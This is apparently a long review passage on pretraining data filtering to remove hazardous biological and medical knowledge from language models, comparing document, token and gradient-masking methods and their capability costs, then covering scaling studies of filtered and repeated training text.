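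The other runs fit this pattern. Both models that used the word list alone in the final phase scored 43.2% on MMLU, while those that used the classifier there scored between 43.9% and 44.8%, whichever filter was used in the main phase. The final phase was unusually rich in science, with research papers making up 23% of its tokens, so a crude filter had more useful scientific text to remove. These differences could still be due to chance. The runs also don't separate the effect of the replacement text from that of the more careful filter, because the best model had both.

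The method depends on a supply of harmless text closely related to the hazardous material being removed. Biology has plenty, since most biology papers have nothing to do with weapons. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to cybersecurity as a harder case because offensive hacking and defence are so closely intertwined. A developer would struggle to find replacement text that teaches only defence.

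O'Brien's team also had a language model rewrite the target papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the altered papers into the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and training on the altered papers often raised WMDP-Bio scores. The team suspects that biology-style text made the models better at exploiting clues in the answer choices.

### Information supplied in the prompt

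After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers from the target domain, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio. But filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of the target papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the summaries, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

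This weakness also reduces the capability loss. A vaccine researcher could give the model the relevant papers and get much of the missing ability back. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. That restriction would not work for a model that anyone can download, because any user could give it the same papers.

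Safeguards that do cover the prompt may reduce capability more than the filter does. The team tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on forbidden subjects. It prevented models from using the summaries, at least until the models were fine-tuned. According to EleutherAI, adding circuit breaking to the model whose data was filtered with the word list throughout training lowered its MMLU score from 43.2% to 39.5% and its HellaSwag score from 55.9% to 48.0%. A variant of the method lowered MMLU only to 42.1% and left HellaSwag slightly higher, at 56.2%.

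### Anthropic's experiment

Chen's team first tried six methods of classifying text as harmful. Two used written rules about harmful content. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received the rules in its prompt. Two more methods compared how well an ordinary model and one trained on harmful documents predicted a text, since the latter should predict harmful text more easily. The last two, a simple classifier based on pairs of adjacent words and a search for listed names, needed the least computation.

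The researchers tested five of the methods on documents written by language models, leaving out the name search because it covers only some kinds of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Running Claude over a whole pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so the team used the small model, either alone or with one of two additions. Adding the name search made no consistent difference. Having Claude check the documents the small model had flagged made the results worse, and the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. The team thinks this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. In O'Brien's runs, by contrast, a second check preserved harmless text and the filter still worked.

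For each comparison, the team trained one model on unfiltered data and another on filtered data. It drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of documents. The comparisons therefore exclude any harm from training on less text.

With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. That is a fall of only 2.9 points, but the team describes it as a 33% reduction because it first subtracts the 25% that guessing would earn:

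(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%.

The filtered model lost one third of the score above chance. If the margins are standard errors, the fall is clearly real, but the true reduction could be roughly 20% to 45%.

The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 33.7% means that it knew about 12 answers in every 100, and 30.8% means that it knew about 8. Always choosing the longest answer would have beaten both models, at least on the biology questions. In the comparison by O'Brien's team, open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61% and 72% on WMDP-Bio. Anthropic's experiment therefore provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model. It also provides little evidence of how much capability such a model would lose, because the effect of removing advanced chemistry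 can't be measured in a model that has learned hardly any.

### How strictness changed the results

The classifier scores every document, and the developer chooses the cut-off. Chen's team trained models with several cut-offs and plotted the harmful score against each of five harmless ones: ordinary prose, program code, MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, and mathematics. An ideal filter would lower the harmful score without changing the harmless ones.

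Filtering did not seem to do any harm on four of the five tests. On the fifth, mathematics, scores were lower than the unfiltered model's at some cut-offs and higher at others, with no steady decline as the filter became stricter. This looks more like noise than damage, since a filter for weapons-related text should rarely remove mathematical text. A loss is more plausible in chemistry and biology, and the team writes that these subjects suffered most when a filter was too aggressive.

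The headline result comes from a cut-off of 0.939, at which no score on harmless tasks fell significantly. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the whole curve tends to pick one whose results were partly luck, so a new pair of runs at 0.939 might do slightly worse.

The way the team scored prose and code also makes small losses hard to see. It used perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to guess among as the model's actual predictions were, and calculated

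score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity).

A score of 1 means no change, and a 1% rise in perplexity lowers it only to 0.99. That rise adds 0.01 to the loss, about as much as the Chinchilla law predicts from cutting a corpus of 100 billion tokens by a tenth.

### Comparing the two studies

The table uses the full WMDP-Bio test for O'Brien's models, including the questions whose answers are easy to guess, because Chen's team did not remove such questions.

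| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" |
| Filter | Word list, plus a classifier in the final phase | One fine-tuned classifier |
| What made up for removed text | Repeated text and harmless biology | Extra documents from a larger pool |
| WMDP score without filter | 52.8% | 33.7% |
| WMDP score with filter | 41.2% | 30.8% |
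| Share of above-chance score lost | 42% | 33% |

O'Brien's experiment is more informative than Chen's. His models had more knowledge to begin with, partly because the team chose a science-heavy final training phase to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score. His team also reported the size of the models and the share of text removed, which Chen's team did not. Chen's results add some evidence that the finding does not depend on one filter or one corpus, and they cover chemistry as well as biology.

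Casper and colleagues, however, report that OpenAI found filtering ineffective in its gpt-oss models, and that filters have worked better on whole fields of science than on niche topics. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds the OpenAI result hard to reconcile with the other two. The results may depend on how a developer filters, as they did when Chen's team added Claude's check, but developers seldom publish enough about their filters for anyone to tell.

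### What multiple-choice tests miss

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* searches for specialist terms and mainly removes papers in virology, public health and medicine. A model can learn the facts in a typical college biology exam without reading research papers, because hundreds of web pages explain them. It could therefore keep its score on MMLU biology and still lose much of the knowledge a hospital microbiologist or vaccine developer would ask about.

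Leaving out MMLU's virology questions widens this gap. The team had a good reason, since those questions overlap with WMDP-Bio and would have mixed the filter's unwanted losses with its intended ones. But virology is also the legitimate subject closest to the filter's target, and neither study separately reports any loss there.

Researchers may even count some of the lost capability as a safety gain. WMDP-Bio tests dual-use knowledge, and one of its six topics is viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. When a filtered model gets a question about viral vectors wrong, researchers count that towards safety, but the model is also less useful to a scientist working on gene therapy. A fall in the WMDP-Bio score is therefore partly a benefit and partly a loss, and the score can't be used to work out how much of each.

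The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because both filters were developed using material related to the test questions. O'Brien's word list came from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and Chen's team compared classifiers on documents written in answer to WMDP questions. A filter built to catch real hazards wherever they appear might have to remove more text, which could reduce capability more than either experiment suggests.

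Besides recalling facts, a working biologist designs experiments, reads images, works out why a procedure failed and weighs papers that disagree. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio does not measure abilities such as interpreting images or using software tools, and MMLU does not measure them either. Their models were also poorly suited to such tasks. They saw some instruction data in the final phase of training but were not trained further as assistants, and EleutherAI warns that they do not follow users' instructions. A filter might do little harm to practical work if the scientist supplies the relevant papers, but a lot if the work depends on background knowledge that nobody thinks to put in the prompt.

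Replying to O'Brien, one reader argued that a capable model could use its general knowledge to reconstruct the dangerous knowledge that a filter removed. The reader thought preventing this would require crippling the model's general capabilities, either by removing all its knowledge of physics and chemistry or by weakening its reasoning. If the reader is right, filtering would protect less against misuse as models improve, but legitimate researchers would also lose less. Results from models that answer fewer than half of MMLU's questions correctly cannot settle this.

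Specialised biological models are also hard to assess. *Evo 2*, a DNA model, and *ESM3-open*, a protein model, both exclude certain viral data from training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. The study therefore trains protein models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees, and measures how much computation it takes to recover the lost ability by fine-tuning.

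## Finer ways of removing knowledge and what they cost nearby subjects

Removing a subject from the training data also weakens nearby subjects. Filters that delete whole documents cause some of this damage needlessly, because they remove harmless passages along with the unwanted ones. Researchers have tried more precise methods: removing single tokens, confining the unwanted knowledge to parameters that they later delete, and training the model to do badly on the unwanted subject. Each method removed more of the target knowledge than document filtering did, but each still weakened nearby subjects. In one set of billion-parameter models with medical knowledge removed, the increase in loss on biology questions was 14% to 35% of the increase on medical questions.

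### Why whole documents are a crude unit

Rathi and Radford built a document classifier for medicine that flagged 18% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu. By their token-level labels, only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting the documents would remove as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also leave a lot of medical text in the rest of the dataset, because about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token and 37% were more than a tenth medical.

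In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) wanted a filter that would catch 99% of the medical documents in the same corpus. This required removing 20% of the tokens, and 55% of the flagged documents were not medical. A more balanced cut-off would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

Models can learn even from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. In 2019, OpenAI found that GPT-2 had picked up basic French from English web pages that only occasionally quoted a French sentence.

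### How to label a token

People can label documents by hand, but nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single topic. They used one that other researchers had built for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The labelling had four steps:

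1. A language model wrote a short description of what each feature responds to, and another picked out the descriptions that concerned medicine. After the researchers dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 features remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this step is meant to catch the whole phrase and not just the last word.
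4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and used it to label the whole corpus.

The fourth step saves computation, since running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much. The classifier needs the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may mean influenza or a computer virus. The researchers combined two small language models of 224 million parameters each, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards. Labelling a corpus this way takes up to about 8% as much computation as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it, and about 0.2% as much as training a 70-billion-parameter model.

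The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894. It disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contain mistakes. Classifiers trained on cruder labels, which marked whole sentences or documents as medical, filtered almost as well.

### Masking and removal

A developer can use the token labels in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context, but the training algorithm ignores the model's predictions of them. With removal, the algorithm also ignores these predictions, but a placeholder replaces each medical token so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences readable but lets the model learn something about medical words from reading them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

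Rathi and Radford compared both with document filtering in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The target domain was medicine, represented by PubMed articles, and the adjacent domain was biology, represented by papers from the bioRxiv archive. They chose medicine because models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons for a filter to have a measurable effect.

The researchers trained 521-million-parameter models with many filtering cut-offs, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and plotted medical loss against biology loss. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering consistently raised biology loss less than document filtering did. This is the main evidence that token filtering is more selective, because it compares the methods at equal strength. The paper charts the difference but doesn't state its size.

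### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The best-known number from the paper describes the intended effect on medicine, not a capability cost. The researchers turned the compute-equivalent comparison into a ratio:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an unfiltered model with equal medical loss.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-removal model on medical text with less than 0.015% of its training compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones.

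The exact slowdown is uncertain. If every model had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the largest used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to lie beyond the measured range. Using loss as the measure also favours token filtering, because the method directly affects how the model learns to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this about masking.

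Ordinary tests avoid that problem and show an effect in the same direction. After some training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored at about chance on Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions and had no visible effect on its other science subjects or the humanities. Document filtering preserved these subjects equally well but removed less medical knowledge.

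The filtered models gave no indication that they lacked the knowledge. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. On common health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Their answers to everyday requests unrelated to medicine were very slightly worse.

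Stricter filters could make up for a poor classifier, given enough training compute, but they also raised loss on everything else. Filtering was also less effective when it started late. When models trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run, their loss of medical ability was equivalent to a training slowdown only about a tenth as large as when filtering began at the start.

### Teaching filtered models to refuse

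A model that invents medical advice is worse than one that declines to give any, so developers would want to train a filtered model to refuse. This might be difficult, since toxicity filters made models worse at recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking made slightly fewer correct refusals than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned poorly which requests to refuse and turned down ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, a loss of usefulness that would not show up in benchmark scores.

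The researchers think the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Recognising toxicity is harder because insults mostly use words the model has seen in harmless contexts. A further test supports this explanation, as small token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text well but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed several subjects might therefore struggle to teach the model a different response to each.

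### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps the unwanted text in training but controls which parameters learn from it. In the Wikipedia experiment, which targeted biology, they reserved a small part of each layer of a 254-million-parameter model: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other processing units. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the remaining text, they switched the reserved parameters off so the model learned to work without them. The rest of the text trained the whole model. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

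The table gives compute-equivalent losses, with gains shown as negative numbers. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

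Selective gradient masking removed the most biology, but its loss in the adjacent subjects was more than five times that of the weak filter. The filters gained on general knowledge because the team held the number of training steps fixed. The 5% loss from gradient masking (6% elsewhere in the paper) means the model needs about that much more training to catch up with an unfiltered one. At the same budget, gradient masking is about 15 percentage points behind the weak filter.

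So the weak filter looks like the better choice for a developer with accurate labels. The case for gradient masking depends on labels being wrong or missing. Shilov's team tested this on the children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew the true language of every story and could hide some of the labels. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the training data included 144 million Spanish tokens that the model could learn from freely. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model's ability in Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many.

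The method still works when some labels are missing because, once labelled Spanish has trained the reserved parameters, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the same ones. The share that leaked into other parameters fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But the method also made the model noticeably worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the final model predicted English only about as well as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

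One training run can also yield two models, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The standard settings are unsuitable for this because the model's compute-equivalent loss of biology capability was already 85% before deletion. Looser settings cut that loss to 30%. Deletion then raised it to 88%, somewhat less removal than either filter achieved.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that handles several subjects at once by giving each its own small module, which the developer can switch on or off. The researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on general text plus four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), each making up about 0.25% of the training data. Performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything,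 and switching off a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering. A developer who wants five combinations of knowledge needs one training run instead of five. According to Roland and colleagues, Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

### Suppression and the spillover ratio

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, while suppression trains it to predict text on that subject badly. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the 20% of FineWeb-Edu that their classifier rated most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the parameters to raise the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. This adds about 2% to training compute and between a third and a half to the memory needed for the parameters and training statistics.

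The table shows how much the loss of their 1.03-billion-parameter models rose compared with an unfiltered model. For unlearning, they applied a method called RMU to the finished document-filtered model to scramble its internal representation of medical text. The last column is the spillover ratio, the rise in biology loss divided by the rise in medical loss.

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Spillover ratio |
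|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 35% |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 33% |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 24% |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 14% |

The biology figures can be divided by the medical ones because both give the loss per token of the correct answer, measured without showing the model any answer choices. But loss is logarithmic, so a ratio of 35% does not mean that the model lost 35% as much knowledge of biology as of medicine. With document filtering, the typical probability of each correct token fell to 64% of its former value in biology and 28% in medicine.

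A low ratio also doesn't mean that little capability was lost. Suppression has the lowest ratio because it damaged medicine so much, but it still raised biology loss more than document filtering alone did. A developer satisfied with moderate removal would do the least harm to biology by only filtering documents. Suppression looks better when the developer wants the target knowledge almost gone, since it hurt medicine more than token filtering did and hurt biology less.

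Token filtering and document filtering have nearly the same ratio here, but this is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is more selective, because the two filters differ in strength. Token filtering raised medical loss more than twice as much as document filtering did, and a document filter strict enough to match it might have done more harm to biology. The comparison still shows that a developer can't expect token filtering to leave biology unaffected.

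The ratios also vary between runs and tests. Across the four model sizes that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the ratio ranged from 24% to 35% for document filtering and from 25% to 34% for token filtering, with no clear trend. For suppression, it fell from 26% in the smallest model to about 15% in the two largest. They trained each model only once, and the biology test has 454 questions. Some of those questions probably concern human physiology, which their filter treats as medicine.

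The effect on nearby subjects was much worse when measured on scientific text. Document filtering in the 113-million-parameter model raised loss on bioRxiv abstracts 1.29 times as much as it raised loss on PubMed articles, while the same model's ratio on exam questions was 0.35. One possible reason is that medical pages supply much of the technical prose in a web corpus, so removing them makes a model worse at reading biology papers even where it still knows the facts.

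Loss on general text barely changed in any of these runs, which is reassuring about general ability but is little evidence about biology. Glarou and Jaggi also experimented with the running averages of recent changes that training algorithms use to guide the next one. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, loss on biology text rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when they were separate. Loss on general text changed by only −0.01, so a developer who checked only general text would not have noticed that the model had become useless for biology.

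### How far medicine resembles hazardous knowledge

Medicine is far more common in training data than weapons knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus, more than twice the share that the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed. Their results may therefore overstate how much a hazard filter would reduce a model's knowledge of biology as a whole.

In another respect, the medical experiments understate the difficulty of removing hazardous knowledge. A classifier can recognise medicine from its vocabulary, but hazardous knowledge is a small part of several subjects and is hazardous because of how someone could use it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) point out in *Mark, Don't Erase* that it shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with the harmless expertise around it. The medical experiments avoid this difficulty by treating all of medicine as the target, including virology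 and immunology. A biosecurity filter would have to keep the legitimate parts of both, such as how vaccines work, and a spillover ratio between medicine and biology cannot show whether it would.

Protein models offer evidence closer to the real problem. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that removing all viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size up to 3 billion parameters, so by that measure the filter had almost no effect outside its target. Among viral proteins, most of the rise in loss was on those from human viruses that are not pathogens of concern, especially retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. On tests of how mutations affect a protein, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model did much worse for retroviruses but hardly any worse for the influenza family.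 A filter can therefore leave neighbouring subjects almost unaffected and still remove more harmless than hazardous ability within the subject it targets.

Choosing which tokens to filter by their effect instead of their topic might help. *Bergson* (2026) describes a test in which a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model was fine-tuned on biosecurity papers. The researchers estimated how much each token improved the model's answers to WMDP-Bio questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering at random. This shows that some tokens matter far more than others for a hazard test, but not that a filter could remove them without harming the model's knowledge of legitimate virology.

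Lee and colleagues keep the hazardous text and mark it instead. Their models learn to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which users never supply. The models kept 93% of the original MMLU score, so even this method noticeably reduced capability.

In cybersecurity, harmful and useful skills are even harder to tell apart. The modular models of Roland's team lost cybersecurity knowledge without getting much worse on general text, which suggests that a developer can remove the whole field with little effect on general performance. But the team used cybersecurity research papers as the target and did not try to separate attack from defence. For a company that sells a coding assistant, it would be more important to measure how well the model still finds and fixes security bugs, which neither loss on general text nor a medical spillover ratio shows.

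## Scaling studies of what restrictions cost at larger training budgets

Removing text reduces a model's capability little as long as the developer has more text than it can use. Kandpal's team trained its 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens, about 6% of the cleaned Common Pile, so deleting half of that corpus at random would hardly have changed the scores, though it would have hurt a run that needed every token. In scaling studies, researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find out how such losses grow. The results suggest that a shortage of text seriously limits developers who use only openly licensed works, but is a minor limit for those who honour opt-outs or filter out hazardous text.

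### Raw and filtered web text

Mohri and colleagues compared datasets by the lowest loss that a model of any size, trained for any length of time, could reach on each. They lacked the resources to train on the whole web, so they worked at a smaller scale. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool, a collection of 240 trillion tokens that Common Crawl gathered before 2023. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples, often for many passes. They compared the smallest sample with five filtered versions of it.

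| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents that don't repeat themselves much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these rules and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
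| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text without duplicates that a quality classifier rates highly | 2.1% | 14 million |

Among models with 15 million parameters, the one trained on raw text still performed worse than those trained on text from the four milder filters after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample, and it showed no sign of catching up. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on raw text outperformed those trained on text from any of the five filters once training was long enough.

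The researchers averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (educational texts written by a language model). This makes the result more surprising, because all three are much cleaner than the raw crawl. Large models trained on unfiltered text were therefore better at predicting the kind of text that filters are meant to select. Scores on three benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

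The team repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, because 14 million may be far too few for a large model and could make DCLM-Baseline look worse than it is. Raw text still gave better results with enough training.

### The crossing point

For a model of a given size, the crossing point is the smallest number of training tokens at which raw text gives a lower loss than filtered text can give with any amount of training. Mohri's team measured how this number changes as the sample grows. To save compute, they tested only the RefinedWeb filter.

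A model with one billion parameters reached the crossover point after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over the 2-billion-token sample and ten passes over the 10-billion-token sample, or roughly 0.7 billion, 6 billion and 100 billion training tokens. With fifteen times as much text, the model took about 150 times as much training to reach that point, because a larger sample contains more good text, which takes longer to exhaust.

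Larger models crossed after fewer passes. The 80-million-parameter model crossed on the smallest sample but not on the largest. In a simplified mathematical model of the process, good and bad text interfere with each other only when the network is too small to represent both. This matches the results but doesn't prove that real language models work this way.

### Tests with junk text

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, the researchers added two kinds of junk to the smallest sample. The first was text made from 10,000 invented "words", each three to eight random letters long. The second was ordinary web documents from outside the sample, with their words shuffled.

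Adding either shuffled documents or random strings made the smallest model worse. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every model trained with shuffled documents did better than the one trained on the original sample, except when shuffled documents outnumbered ordinary text by eight to one. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large model can evidently use that. The random strings contained nothing to learn, but they did less damage to larger models.

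Shuffled text did have a lasting drawback. It is impossible to tell from the first word whether a document is shuffled, and predictions of opening words showed no benefit. Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks reliable to be more harmful than gibberish. Enough documents stating that Copenhagen is the capital of France would presumably teach a model that it is. To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for documents related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. For college biology, an average of 2.67 documents supported the correct answer and 0.17 contradicted it. The other three subjects they checked had similarly low or lower proportions of contradicting documents.

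These results weaken one argument for filtering, that bad text makes a large model less capable. The team did not test whether such text makes the model abusive or dangerous.

### The forecast of 10³⁰ operations

The samples were tiny compared with the web, so Mohri's team extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens. They fitted the trend twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio in the model DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes over the text. Both fits predicted that the raw crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations.

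The agreement between the two fits is less reassuring than it seems, because they rest on the same measurements and imply very different models. By the usual approximation, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations and 600 tokens per parameter would have about 17 trillion parameters, and its training would take 42 passes over the crawl. With the same number of operations but only four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

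The forecast also extrapolates to more than a billion times the compute at which the one-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point on the largest sample, about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Some curves may never cross, since loss began to rise again in runs with over a hundred passes. The full crawl contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample does. The forecast concerns only RefinedWeb, and a better filter could stay ahead for longer.

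### How far current models are from that point

Developers train models with far fewer than 10³⁰ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining losses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. The forecast is at least 10,000 times higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. A reply to that post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still about 2,000 times below the forecast.

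Whether the gap will close is disputed. Mohri's team cites a forecast of 10²⁹ operations per run by 2030. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. Better algorithms might also move the crossing point, since the forecast assumes today's standard methods.

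But the forecast is for when RefinedWeb becomes worse than no filter, and text can run short much earlier. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 20 trillion tokens at 25 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio when text is plentiful, and 100 trillion at DeepSeek's ratio. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, so a run at DeepSeek's ratio would need three passes over them. It would need 26 passes over DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens. Developers have other sources, such as newer crawls and licensed books, and few disclose how much text they hold. Still, a developer with a strict quality filter may already be repeating text, in which case any further restriction means more repetition.

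### What a repeated token is worth

The usual rule that four passes are nearly harmless comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. Gains continued up to about 16 passes and then faded quickly. The study's law treats repeated text as a smaller amount of new text. With a fitted constant of about 15, it is

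equivalent new tokens = distinct tokens × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1) / 15))].

Training on the same text for four passes is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value more directly. For each model that repeated its text, they found how many new tokens would have given the same loss and calculated

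value of a repeated token = (equivalent new tokens − distinct tokens) / repeated tokens.

Suppose a model makes four passes over 10 billion tokens, so 30 billion of its 40 billion training tokens are repeats. If it does as well as a model trained on 31 billion new tokens, each repeated token was worth (31 − 10) / 30 = 0.7 of a new one.

Tokens repeated in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as new ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. The 2023 law can't represent this harm because it never gives a repeated token a negative value.

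The size of the model matters when the amount of text is fixed. With one billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong found that the harm depends on a single quantity:

z = (passes − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens

extra loss ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07

The loss here is in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. For one billion distinct tokens, the fitted curves predict the lowest loss at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes over the data, and any compute beyond that raised the predicted loss. A developer with a fixed supply of text therefore can't keep improving a model just by making it larger or training it for longer.

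The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating each portion of the text before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out, far more than most changes in the number of passes did.

### The supply of openly licensed text

These results make it possible to estimate how large a model openly licensed text can support. The cleaned Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens. Kandpal's team used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The runs averaged about 2.2 and 4.3 passes over the data, but in the first run the team repeated small sources and those it judged to be good up to six times. The second run used the same mixture for twice as long, and some sources reached 16 passes.

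Kandpal and colleagues call this repetition excessive and think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better. But the average effect was probably small. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.3 passes, z is 0.05, and Chai and Xiong's formula gives an extra loss of less than 0.001 bits per byte. The true figure is probably higher, because Chai and Xiong also found that concentrating the repeats on part of the text raises the loss. Even so, at this size, the kinds of text missing from the Common Pile probably matter more than the amount.

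The shortage becomes severe in larger models. If the best model size grows in proportion to the supply of text, 460 billion distinct tokens would support a model with about 140 billion parameters, trained for five or six passes. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, one fiftieth of 10²⁶. This estimate extrapolates from a supply of text 460 times smaller, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, a developer limited to this corpus would probably run out of useful text well before reaching the compute budgets of today's leading models.

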